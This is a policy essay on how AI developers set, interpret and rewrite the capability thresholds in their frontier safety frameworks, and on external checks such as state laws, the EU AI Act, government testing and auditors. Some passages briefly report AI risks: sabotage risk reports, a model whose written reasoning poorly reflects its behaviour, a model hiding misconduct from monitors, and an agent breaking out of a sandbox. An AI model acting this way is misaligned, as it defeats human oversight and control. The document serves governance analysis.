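A developer can also use its discretion to be cautious. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards against help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, although it hadn't determined that the model had reached the threshold that required them. It added filters that monitored conversations in real time and more than 100 security controls, including a limit on how fast data could leave the computers that held the model's weights. Because the weights are so large, the limit would slow any theft and give security staff time to notice it. Anthropic said it might remove the protections if it later concluded that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

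Anthropic deserves credit for this, but its policy at the time also encouraged it. The policy required the stricter safeguards unless Anthropic had determined that a model was sufficiently far below the threshold, so they applied even when Anthropic was unsure.

The policy no longer treats doubt this way for automated AI research. In February 2026, Anthropic relied on what it admitted were subjective assessments to conclude that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached its earlier threshold. It also published a report on the risk of Opus 4.6 sabotaging its work, so that safety wouldn't depend on those assessments alone. It had promised such a report for every model clearly stronger than Opus 4.5.

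Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced the policy. Under the current version, the threshold for automated research is met "if we determine" that one of its two conditions holds, and it is not met if Anthropic is unsure.

#### A speed-up of 1.97

This change mattered within months. In a risk report covering its models as of 15 July 2026, Anthropic said the evidence suggested an acceleration below the factor of 2 that its speed test requires. METR saw an unredacted version of the report. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the figures in that version and thought the public version understated the acceleration.

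A shortfall of 0.03 is surely smaller than the error in any measurement of AI progress, so somebody had to judge whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards saying it hadn't. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from these models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Under a rule like the one for Opus 4, that doubt would have been enough to require stricter measures.

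METR had also disagreed with Anthropic's previous risk report, from February. It judged that neither the reasoning nor the evidence adequately supported the conclusion that catastrophic risk from automated research was very low (METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*). METR was criticizing Anthropic's argument and did not conclude that the risk was high. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public report to reflect its updated review, so the objection seems to have had some effect.

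#### The November finding

Anthropic then made a finding that it could have postponed. While preparing to sell shares to the public, it told investors on 2 November that it might "imminently meet" the threshold. On 9 November, it wrote in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that this model didn't meet the threshold, though the assessment was uncertain. The next day, it told investors that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Zinner points out that the statements of 9 and 10 November can both be true, because Anthropic's policy also counts a doubling that the company expects but hasn't yet observed.

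A good reason to count expectations is that benchmark scores reveal a speed-up only after the research is finished. Anthropic admitted in the 2 November filing that it had previously noticed an acceleration only afterwards. A company that wanted to avoid the finding could have waited for more data.

But outsiders can't check Anthropic's forecast, because the filing doesn't specify which future models the company has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when. METR had extensive access to Anthropic's internal data for a separate investigation, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the information could help other developers move faster. That is a real danger if fast progress is the concern, but a company that wanted to keep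 commercial secrets would also give this reason.

The consequences of the finding are also unclear. Compulsory outside review of heavily redacted risk reports and the promises to delay development both depend on a "highly capable" model, meaning one that Anthropic concludes has crossed the threshold. In November Anthropic found that the threshold had been met but did not identify a model that had crossed it, and said it was still evaluating the implications.

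### Granting exceptions

OpenAI's 2025 framework allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI must confirm that the risk has changed and announce the adjustment publicly. It must also judge that the adjustment wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

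Suppose OpenAI's filter stops 95% of attempts to get help with a weapon, and a rival releases an equally capable model whose filter stops 50%. Anyone planning an attack will use the rival's model. OpenAI's filter would do little to prevent attacks, but it would still block some legitimate biologists, who may also switch to the rival. OpenAI could loosen its filter to stop 60% of attempts and still be more protective than its rival.

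But the rival may later raise its own figure to 90%, which would make OpenAI's model the easiest one to misuse until OpenAI restores the old filter. In the meantime, a third company with a similar exception could cite OpenAI's 60% as a reason to relax its own filter. Each step might add little risk beyond what was already available, yet the whole industry could end up well below 95%. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) warn in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a study by the research group SaferAI, that standards could weaken collectively in this way because several companies measure risk relative to their competitors.

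OpenAI also decides whether the rival's model is high-risk and whether its safeguards are comparable. Both are hard to judge from outside the rival company, and OpenAI would be judging a competitor that was taking its customers. The duty to announce an adjustment is the best protection because it would give the rival and independent experts a chance to dispute OpenAI's account.

An exception for competition isn't necessarily worse than having none. Without one, a company facing a careless rival might drop its framework or quietly interpret its thresholds more loosely. An announced exception at least leaves the original standard in place for comparison.

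### Rewriting the rule

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm unless the company has measures in place to keep the risk acceptable. GovAI explains that this included a commitment to pause development. Anthropic removed that commitment in February 2026, leaving only its promises to delay in two situations that depend on its competitors.

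In explaining the change, Anthropic said it had hoped that when a model crossed a threshold, the evidence would persuade other companies and governments to act. Instead, its models entered what it calls a "zone of ambiguity". They passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were unclear, and stronger models had come out by the time such studies were finished.

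Anthropic also doubted that it could meet its higher safety standards alone. RAND's top level of security for model weights, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, is "currently not possible" according to RAND and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic said it could have technically kept its promise by defining the future safeguards to be easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the policy's purpose. In a statement to Business Insider, reported by Firstpost, it cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation.

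Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken its commitments, and that some now regarded all such promises by AI companies as worthless. Anthropic had from the start reserved the right to revise its policy. But a promise to pause is useful mainly because a company should keep it even when pausing requires a large sacrifice, and people who had relied on Anthropic's promise learned that the company would keep it only until it decided the sacrifice was too great.

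Anthropic feared having to stop while less careful companies continued, but it acknowledges that this had not yet happened when it dropped the promise. One can see this as honest, since the company didn't wait until the rule was about to bind it. It also means that nobody will find out whether Anthropic would have kept the promise.

Some smaller revisions had a similar effect. In May 2025, Anthropic decided that its security didn't have to withstand sophisticated employees who turned against the company or any employees working for a foreign state. The previous version of the requirement had excluded only highly sophisticated employees working for a state. Anthropic argued that terrorists were more likely to get help by bypassing a model's filters than by stealing its weights, and that few employees could steal them. The argument may be right, but Anthropic made it just as the requirement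 was taking effect with the stricter safeguards for Opus 4.

Other revisions gave outsiders more power. In April 2026 Anthropic allowed its Long-Term Benefit Trust to request an outside review of any risk report, and required the trust's approval of the reviewers. In July, citing the need to protect sensitive information, it began requiring that the unredacted reports go to at least 200 employees, rather than to all staff with regular clearance. The same revision made the threshold for automated research harder to meet by ruling out a constant rate of progress, but four months later Anthropic found that the threshold had been met.

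Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between late February and early July 2026. Its board must approve each change after consulting the trust, and the company must publish the new version by the day it takes effect, with a record of what changed. These rules let outsiders trace each change, but don't guarantee them time to object before it takes effect.

### What outside assessors found

A few well-documented cases can't show how much discretion developers have in general. Stelling and colleagues assessed the frameworks of 12 companies more systematically. They scored each one on 65 weighted criteria, for a total of 780 scores, and gave a quotation and a reason for each. Stelling and colleagues grouped the criteria into four areas:

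| Area | What a framework should contain | Median score | Best practice from all companies combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | Ways to find known and unknown dangers and work out how they could cause harm | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | The maximum acceptable risk, and measurable thresholds based on it | 17% | 39% |
| Risk treatment | Safeguards specified in advance, and checks that they work | 21% | 54% |
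| Risk governance | Clear decision-makers, independent oversight and openness | 20% | 75% |

Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34%, and Cohere the lowest, 8%. The median was 18%. The last column shows the best score any company achieved on each criterion. A company that copied the practices behind all of these scores would score 54% overall, three times the median.

The findings closely match the critique. Most companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development, and don't make clear who has the final decision or a veto. All 12 scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. The median score for having an executive in charge of risk was zero, although Anthropic scored 75%. Seven companies scored zero for involving internal auditors. Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks may work better for helping companies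 improve their own practices than for helping outsiders hold them to account.

The percentages depend on what the frameworks are compared with. Stelling and colleagues took their criteria from an earlier paper that adapted practices from industries such as nuclear power, aviation and banking. These industries had decades to learn from accidents, and an aircraft engineer can estimate the chance that a part will fail far better than anyone can estimate the chance that a model will help a terrorist. The researchers accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. They also caution that their scoring involves judgement and that they looked for the presence of commitments rather than their quality. They add that companies may behave differently from what they have written, which means a company could raise its score by publishing promises it didn't keep.

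The study came out in December 2025, so Anthropic's 34% doesn't reflect the removal of its commitment to pause. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, does reflect it, using evidence collected up to 3 June. Seven experts reviewed evidence on 37 indicators and graded nine companies in six areas. Anthropic got the best overall grade, a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each. For their safety frameworks alone, the three received a B-, a C+ and a C. Meta got a C-, and DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

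According to the index, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or cancelled promises to pause unilaterally if their models approached dangerous levels. The reviewers called this a "moving goalpost". The index also recommends that OpenAI remove its leadership's power to override the Safety Advisory Group. It finds it unclear which body inside Google DeepMind could stop a release without its executives' agreement.

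The grades rest on the reviewers' opinions more openly than SaferAI's scores do. Each reviewer decided how much weight to give each indicator, and the Future of Life Institute published only the averages, so readers can't tell whether the reviewers behind a C mostly agreed or were sharply divided. The institute campaigns for stronger AI regulation, and one of the seven reviewers founded Encode, whose general counsel has criticised OpenAI over its framework. The index also assesses frameworks under the same four headings as SaferAI's study, so the two shouldn't count as fully independent evidence. Still, they used different judges, and both found that even the leading company leaves many important decisions to its own discretion.

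### How good is the defence?

Developers have four main arguments for keeping this discretion, and the cases support some of them better than others.

The first argument for developer discretion is that developers know their models best. This is true, and METR could assess the speed of Anthropic's research only because Anthropic gave it internal data. But developers can share what they know. With that data, METR worked out that Anthropic stood at 1.97 against a threshold of 2, and questioned the public account. Developers' knowledge is a good reason for them to run many of the tests, but it doesn't explain why they should also have the final say on the results.

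Fixed rules also become outdated quickly. Anthropic's three-month testing deadline and its sixfold margin both proved impractical, and it has had to reword its threshold for automated research twice since February 2026. So developers, or whoever sets the thresholds, need some power to revise them. That need justifies Anthropic's revisions to its testing rules fairly well, since Anthropic explained what had gone wrong with the old ones. It justifies OpenAI's February reading of its own framework much less. OpenAI had written the rule unclearly ten months earlier and could have fixed it at any time before releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, which hadn't made the rule obsolete.

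A third argument is that companies may not adopt voluntary rules at all if the rules are too rigid. Anthropic credits its first policy with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar ones within months, and fewer companies might have copied a stricter one. Anthropic later dropped its promise to pause, the most rigid rule in the policy, which supports this argument. But critics can cite the same evidence to argue that if a company that takes safety unusually seriously won't keep a difficult promise while its rivals make none, voluntary rules will tend to be weakest when the stakes are highest.

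SaferAI's comparison also suggests that companies could be stricter than they are. Each practice behind the 54% score was already in use by at least one competitor. Adopting all of them together might be too much for one company, but naming an executive responsible for risk, or making clear who can stop a release, is a small burden compared with delaying a model.

Finally, a published threshold lets outsiders object. Without OpenAI's framework, the Midas Project couldn't have accused OpenAI of a specific breach. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), published on 6 November, Ajeya Cotra compared Anthropic's published definition with METR's public report and concluded that the threshold had already been crossed. Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in its investigation of Anthropic or see the unredacted findings. METR had found that Anthropic's models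 improved about twice as fast between October 2025 and October 2026 as in the previous twelve months, and that automation was probably the main reason the faster pace had continued.

Four days later, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations, not on the observed doubling that Cotra described, and there is no evidence that the criticism prompted the announcement. But the public could at least compare the announcement with the criticism. An AGI threshold like the one in OpenAI's charter, which has no test or baseline, wouldn't have allowed such a precise objection.

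However, objections have limits. Cotra had to take METR's view of the causes on trust because Anthropic had redacted the reasons for it. The Midas Project could say OpenAI's autonomy tests were inadequate, but it couldn't run better ones on the version OpenAI's staff were using. A company can also listen to an objection and carry on, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.3-Codex.

The critique is strongest on how developers word and rewrite their thresholds, where OpenAI and Anthropic each settled a question about their own obligations in their own favour. It is weaker on how they interpret results. With Opus 4, GPT-5.3-Codex's hacking ability, Astra and the November finding on automated research, the companies took precautions or made findings that the evidence didn't require. These cases may not be typical, because a company has an incentive to publicise its caution, while a dangerous result that it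 explained away might never become known. Exceptions also pose a risk, but there is no comparable case to judge it by.

How much each company stood to lose may explain much of the difference. Anthropic described its safeguards for Opus 4 as feasible at a reasonable cost, and the filters needed only moderate extra computing power. Pausing as promised could have lost Anthropic its place among the leading developers. OpenAI made a larger sacrifice for Astra than the Opus 4 safeguards required, holding up important training runs for weeks, but it could expect to release Astra soon afterwards, and did. No developer is publicly known to have used its discretion to give up a leading model altogether, or to stop long enough that a rival could overtake it.

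## Who else could set or check the thresholds?

A developer could hand over to outsiders any of the five parts of a trigger: the definition, the test, the decision, the consequence or the power to change the rule. OpenAI once agreed to let a panel of experts overrule its judgment about AGI. Candidates for a similar role on dangerous abilities include rival companies, state governments, the European Commission, US security agencies and auditors. The table lists the arrangements roughly in order of how much control they take from the developer.

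| Arrangement | What outsiders control | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Limits that developers agree on together | The definition and changes to it, shared with rivals | Proposed |
| State laws that enforce a company's own framework | Part of the consequence | California's in force; New York's and Illinois's begin in January 2027 |
| The EU's AI Act | Which models it covers, the duties that follow and changes to both | In force |
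| US government testing before release | The definition, the test and the decision about which models count | Voluntary |
| Auditors under the White House accord | A check on the developer's test and decision | Voluntary; companies are to hire auditors by 31 December |
| Dario Amodei's plan for a federal law | Potentially all five parts | Proposed |

### Limits that developers set together

On 21 September 2026, less than three weeks after releasing Astra, OpenAI published *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, which proposed common ways of measuring models and reporting incidents, and a mechanism for fitting national and international standards together. OpenAI wanted the United States to lead this work, which would include standards for AI that improves itself, according to Constantin's *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards* (2026). Two days later, Altman told the UN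 Security Council that no level of catastrophic risk from AI is acceptable, as Stanciuc reported in *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down* (2026).

The following week, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error. Ideally, the documents would be as rigorous as the safety cases that engineers write for aircraft and nuclear plants. OpenAI called that level of rigor an "aspirational north star" because models behave in hard-to-predict ways at each new level of ability.

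A more specific proposal followed on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, signed by Altman and Brockman. Its first principle is that developers should agree on limits to how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, and could loosen those limits as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow. Its second is that a developer should have to show that its safeguards are sufficient before moving past each capability threshold.

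The second principle resembles OpenAI's existing framework, except that all developers would share the thresholds. The first goes further than typical frontier safety frameworks, which let a developer with good enough safeguards build AI of any ability. Altman and Brockman doubt that safeguards can always keep up with AI's abilities. They wrote that even if AI were perfectly aligned, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*).

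They want the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. This is a sensible place to start, since many other safeguards rely on someone noticing when a model misbehaves, and OpenAI had found that Astra's written reasoning was a less reliable guide to its behaviour than its predecessor's was. A tester might hide 100 forbidden actions in records of a model's work and count how many the monitors catch. If they caught 95 for one model and only 70 for the next, the developer would have a reason to stop and improve its monitoring. The test wouldn't be conclusive, because a model might hide its own misconduct better than the tester hid the examples.

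#### How perplexity works

Shared limits need a shared scale, and OpenAI suggests perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. Before each word, the model gives every possible next word a probability. The score depends on the probabilities it gave to the words that actually came next. If those were p₁, p₂ and so on, up to p_N for the last of N words, then:

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

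Suppose a model gives the next three words of a text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64, and the cube root of that is 1/4. The perplexity is the inverse, 4, which means that the model's uncertainty was, on average, the same as in a choice among four equally likely words. A better model might give the same words probabilities of 1/2, 1/2 and 1/4, for a perplexity of about 2.5. A model that always gave the right word a probability of 1 would have a perplexity of 1.

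*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) makes the case for using this measure to compare developers. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that the many techniques behind modern AI mostly harness an intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a model to predict a very large amount of data. He published OpenAI's scores even though they show competitors where the company stands.

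Perplexity has some advantages over a set of exam questions. A developer can calculate it before teaching the model to follow instructions or use tools, so it can give an early warning. It also reflects improvements in training methods, which a limit on computing power would miss. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes a METR employee who posts as Tenobrus. Speaking personally, he thought perplexity was "directionally much better than just compute" for this reason, although he wasn't sure it was exactly the right measure.

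Mowshowitz also supports publishing the scores, but sees two problems with regulating by them. One is that companies' scores aren't directly comparable. Models split text into tokens, which may be whole words or fragments, and each company splits it differently. For example, two models might each give the word "unbelievable" a probability of 1/64. If the first treats it as a single token, its perplexity on that word is 64. If the second splits it into three tokens and gives each a probability of 1/4, its perplexity is 4, although both predicted the word equally well. Scoring per letter rather than per token would solve this.

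The choice of text is harder to standardise. Pachocki's scores measure how well OpenAI's models predict OpenAI's own code, which the company can't reasonably share with competitors. A public text would be worse, because a company could train on it. Developers would probably need a neutral organisation to keep a text secret and run every company's models on it, so they would no longer control the whole test.

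Mowshowitz also objects that perplexity reflects only pretraining, the first stage of building a model, and so misses "at least half the picture". GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 score about the same on OpenAI's graph, although GPT-5.2 came nearly three years later and could do far more. Most of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later stages of training and from models that reason at length. A perplexity limit just beyond GPT-4 would therefore have allowed nearly all of that progress.

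Pretraining has since started to improve again. METR calculated from OpenAI's data that prediction error had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025 (*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, 2026). Perplexity would have shown this change. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the graph is an artefact of how OpenAI measured the error. Mowshowitz doubts that, but notes that OpenAI admits using only a small amount of test text.

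Even a perfect score for prediction wouldn't show when a model becomes dangerous. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime critic of AI development, wrote that "not one soul upon the Earth predicted which capabilities would fall where" on the graph. Developers could use a perplexity threshold to decide when to run more tests, but it couldn't replace those tests.

#### What the essay leaves undefined

OpenAI's November essay gives no figure for the first limit. As Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, it also doesn't settle who would check that companies follow the rules or what would happen if they didn't. Of the five parts, the essay proposes a way of writing the definition and a general consequence, but no judge. The education researcher Stephen Downes, in *People must remain in control of the future* (2026), called it a fancy way of saying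 that "there are no limits".

That criticism is a little unfair to an essay meant as a starting point, but OpenAI has left such questions open before. In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), it wrote that decisions about the most powerful systems need strong public oversight, and admitted that it didn't yet know how to design a mechanism for this. In November 2026, it again left the largest question, how far superintelligence should exceed people, for society to decide.

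A broader worry is that developers who set limits together are still setting their own limits. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a response to an earlier proposal by Amodei, Karpf (2026) asks whether the AI industry should be allowed to "police and regulate itself". The leading companies all want to sell stronger models, so they might agree on a limit that none of them expects to reach soon.

OpenAI replies that a company acting alone puts itself at a disadvantage by being cautious. After one of its agents broke out of a sandbox, the company stopped training and testing its strongest models for a time in September, "at a real competitive cost", as Constantin quotes it. No shared limit is in force for now, but one would put rivals under the same restriction. It would also stop any one company from quietly loosening the rule, since its rivals would have to agree and would have a motive to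 expose cheating. Both effects improve on a self-defined threshold, but they protect companies from one another better than they protect the public from the companies as a group.

### Laws that enforce a company's own thresholds

A state can let companies set their own thresholds and penalize them for breaking their commitments. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, does this. It applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. They must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks.

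The statute requires the framework to describe how the company goes about "defining and assessing thresholds used by the large frontier developer". The law defines catastrophic risk as a material risk that a single incident of certain kinds will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. But it doesn't specify how capable a model must be before it poses such a risk, or which safeguards the developer must then apply. The developer therefore still sets the thresholds and checks whether its models have reached them, though the state could fine it for ignoring a threshold it had written down.

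New York and Illinois have followed California. From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require developers above the same revenue line to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

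These laws only partly limit a developer's control over what happens when a model crosses a threshold. The company still decides what counts as dangerous and whether its model qualifies, and it can rewrite its framework. In California, it must publish any material change and a justification within 30 days, but it doesn't need anyone's approval.

A law that enforces a company's own framework can only be as strict as that framework. Under SB 53, California can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation of its framework, but Stelling and colleagues warn that what counts as a violation remains legally unclear. Violations could therefore be hard to prove. For example, when a watchdog accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 over GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI called its own wording ambiguous.

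The law may even favor vague promises. Suppose one company promises to stop training within 24 hours if a model passes a named test, and another promises to "consider appropriate measures". If both keep training for a week after their models pass that test, only the first has clearly broken its framework, so a careful lawyer would advise it to make its promise vaguer.

The fines are also small for the largest developers. OpenAI took in about $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). That is about $4.5 million an hour, so the maximum penalty for one violation is less than 15 minutes' revenue, and probably less than the cost of delaying training by a day.

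Supporters of these laws can point to pressures other than money. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk, protects employees who report serious dangers, and requires the company to send California summaries of the risks from using its models internally. Before 2026, a company could drop its framework without explanation. Now a large developer in California must have one, and outsiders can compare its conduct with a framework that has legal force.

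Illinois's audits might deal with some of the vagueness, depending on what auditors do when they find it. An auditor can tell that a company took 45 days to run a test it had promised within 30. If the framework requires "adequate" safeguards, the auditor has no fixed standard to apply, but could report that nobody can tell whether the company complied. That would be embarrassing enough to encourage clearer rules. But an annual audit would come too late for many models. OpenAI released Astra 27 days after warning that the model might have reached a critical level of hacking ability, and an auditor the following summer could only say whether the company had acted properly.

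### Thresholds set by law

The EU's AI Act sets a threshold itself rather than leaving it to developers. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" once its training has used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's figure. The developer must then notify the European Commission, assess and reduce the model's risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents.

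The Commission can also add a model below the threshold to the list, or raise or lower the threshold. A developer may argue that its model crosses the threshold without posing systemic risk, but the Commission decides. The developer therefore has little control over how the threshold is defined, what happens when a model crosses it, or whether the rule changes. The developer still does the counting, but this gives it little room to influence the result.

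Computing power is easy to measure because a developer knows how many chips it used, how fast they worked and for how long. With 10,000 chips that each perform 400 trillion useful operations a second, a training run would cross the EU's threshold in about 29 days. The developer could work this out before starting, but it can test a model's hacking ability only once the model exists. Outsiders can also roughly check the figure, since a large data centre is hard to hide and its electricity bills show how much power it uses.

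But computing power is only one input to a model's ability, which also depends on how well the developer uses that power. In Anthropic's example of AI progress, developers become three times as efficient at using computing power each year. At that rate, a model trained in 2028 with about 1.1 × 10²⁴ operations, far below the threshold, could match one trained in 2026 with 10²⁵. If the threshold doesn't change, some models will fall below it despite being more capable than earlier models that were above it.

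The kind of training also matters. A specialised model for designing proteins might be dangerous after a small fraction of the training that a general chatbot needs, and a developer can improve a finished model by giving it better tools or more computing time for each answer. A large model trained badly, or on the wrong data, might pass the threshold without being particularly good at anything.

For these reasons, computing power would be a bad trigger for specific safeguards. The EU mainly uses it to decide which developers must look for dangers, and it suits that purpose better. If the threshold catches a fairly harmless model, the company only has to write a risk assessment, and the EU can still add individual models that the threshold misses. California similarly uses its own computing threshold to identify the developers its law covers.

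#### The code of practice

For the next step, deciding how dangerous a model is, the EU relies on its code of practice, published in July 2025. Companies can sign the code to show that they comply with the Act. As Stelling and colleagues explain, signatories must give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria. For each systemic risk, including help with weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation, the company must "define appropriate systemic risk tiers". The tiers must be measurable and refer to a model's capabilities, and at least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached.

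So the company still writes the thresholds, but it has to do so in a form that others can check. A tier defined as "significant help to novices" would also need a measure, such as how much a model raises novices' success rate at a particular laboratory task. The requirement to define a tier not yet reached is useful because it makes the developer decide in advance what would be worse, instead of describing only the dangers its current model already presents.

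Two signatories can still set different tiers for the same danger. One might act when a model raises novices' success rate from 10% to 20%, and the other only when it reaches 50%. A single number would be fairer, but regulators would have to choose it with less evidence than the companies have. Under the code, the AI Office sees every signatory's framework and can ask the second company why its threshold is so much higher than the first's. Over time, the office could use the best answers to write a common rule.

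The EU also has stronger penalties than the American states. It can fine a developer of general-purpose models up to 3% of the developer's worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million if that is higher. For a company with revenue of $20 billion, the maximum fine is $600 million, compared with $1 million for a single violation in California.

The EU's weak point is timing. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models itself and demand access through their programming interface or source code, if a company's documents are inadequate or the Commission's scientific panel raises an alert. But The Next Web describes these as powers over models already on the market, not a check required before release. The break-in at Hugging Face happened during testing inside OpenAI, before any customer had used the stronger of the two models involved.

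### Government testing before release

The United States has no comparable federal law, but under the executive order of June 2026, developers can give federal agencies access to some models for up to 30 days before a broad release. The National Security Agency uses classified tests to determine which models are covered. Taking part is voluntary, so formally, the company still decides what happens next.

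After the government examined Astra, Brockman said that officials hadn't reported anything OpenAI needed to change. The Next Web considered this less reassuring than it sounds, because OpenAI didn't need their approval. Officials might have found Astra acceptable, or they might have found problems but had no power to make OpenAI fix them.

The government has had more influence than the order suggests. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology abroad, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. The department let them return on 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October 2026 analysis in Lawfare, describes the result as a de facto licensing system.

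This makes the arrangement the most powerful external check in operation and the hardest to assess. Companies can't learn from published rules which abilities will get a model withdrawn or how to get it restored. The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) that officials were still declining to explain the framework in early November. An administration with that much discretion could treat a company it favoured more leniently than one it disliked, and outsiders would struggle to tell favouritism from a real difference between the models.

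Some of the secrecy is justified. If the government published its hacking tests, developers could train models to pass them and attackers could study them. The agency also knows about enemy capabilities and unrepaired flaws that no company should see. But it could keep the test questions secret and still publish the rule, including the kinds of ability it tests, the threshold score, who makes the decision, how long a review may take and how a company can appeal.

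### Outside auditors

On 29 September 2026, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The accord covers AI in general, because an executive order issued that day told federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" for all AI (law firm Arnold & Porter, *What's In A Name?*, 2026).

The accord is voluntary but now has deadlines. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. The minimum standards for internal controls, which the auditors would check against, are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors.

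An auditor checks the developer's test and decision but doesn't replace either. This can reveal how close a company is to a threshold. METR, for example, worked out from Anthropic's unpublished figures that the company stood at 1.97 against a threshold of 2. But Anthropic decided how much of METR's evidence the public could read. An auditor without the right to publish can tell a company that it is wrong, and the company can still ignore it.

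An auditor chosen and paid by the company it audits has a conflict of interest, because the company can choose a more lenient one next time. Accounting firms have the same problem, which hurt investors in Enron, an energy company that collapsed in 2001. Congress kept outside audits but set up a public board to inspect the auditors of listed companies, and limited the other services they could sell to their clients. AI auditors could work under similar rules, perhaps with a public body assigning them and a duty to report serious disagreements to it. The published terms of the accord's December deadline require only that the companies hire an auditor.

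The accord might also support OpenAI's shared limits. According to Mowshowitz, Altman noted that the companies had agreed under the accord to establish standards and best practices, and thought a discussion of perplexity could help them do so. If the signatories adopted a common measure, the auditors would be natural candidates to check it.

### Amodei's plan

On the day OpenAI published its essay about shared limits, Dario Amodei proposed a federal law. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists five elements: mandatory risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside the companies, speed limits on AI that improves AI, and control over the pace of the most advanced models. Under the proposal, the government could block training it considered too risky. Amodei still opposes a general pause, which he considers infeasible and undesirable.

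A law of this kind could take all five parts of the trigger away from the developer. Legislators or an agency would write the threshold, outsiders would run or check the tests, and officials would decide whether training could continue. The law would also apply to models before release, when the EU's powers are weakest.

The speed limit is the most unusual element. After building a much stronger model, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. The wait would give testers time to find problems before the new model could pass them on to its successor. It would also slow the cycle in which better AI produces better AI. If a company built a much stronger model every 120 days, a 75-day wait would leave each model only 45 days to help with research before its successor was ready, although the company could keep using older models throughout.

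A waiting period needs less measurement than a ban because it is mild enough to apply in doubtful cases. But someone must still decide what "much stronger" means. If the rule applied to any model that scored at least 10 points higher than the previous one on some index, a company could avoid it by releasing a series of models that each improved by 9. The rule would have to be based on the total gain since the last waiting period.

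Anthropic has started with a weaker version. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to work on the next one, and that it is delaying the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Fourteen days is about half the time OpenAI needed to go from the warning about Astra to its release. Anthropic has also begun working with embedded evaluators, who have access similar to employees'. Until a law exists, all these measures are self-defined, and Anthropic could end them.

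#### The charge of regulatory capture

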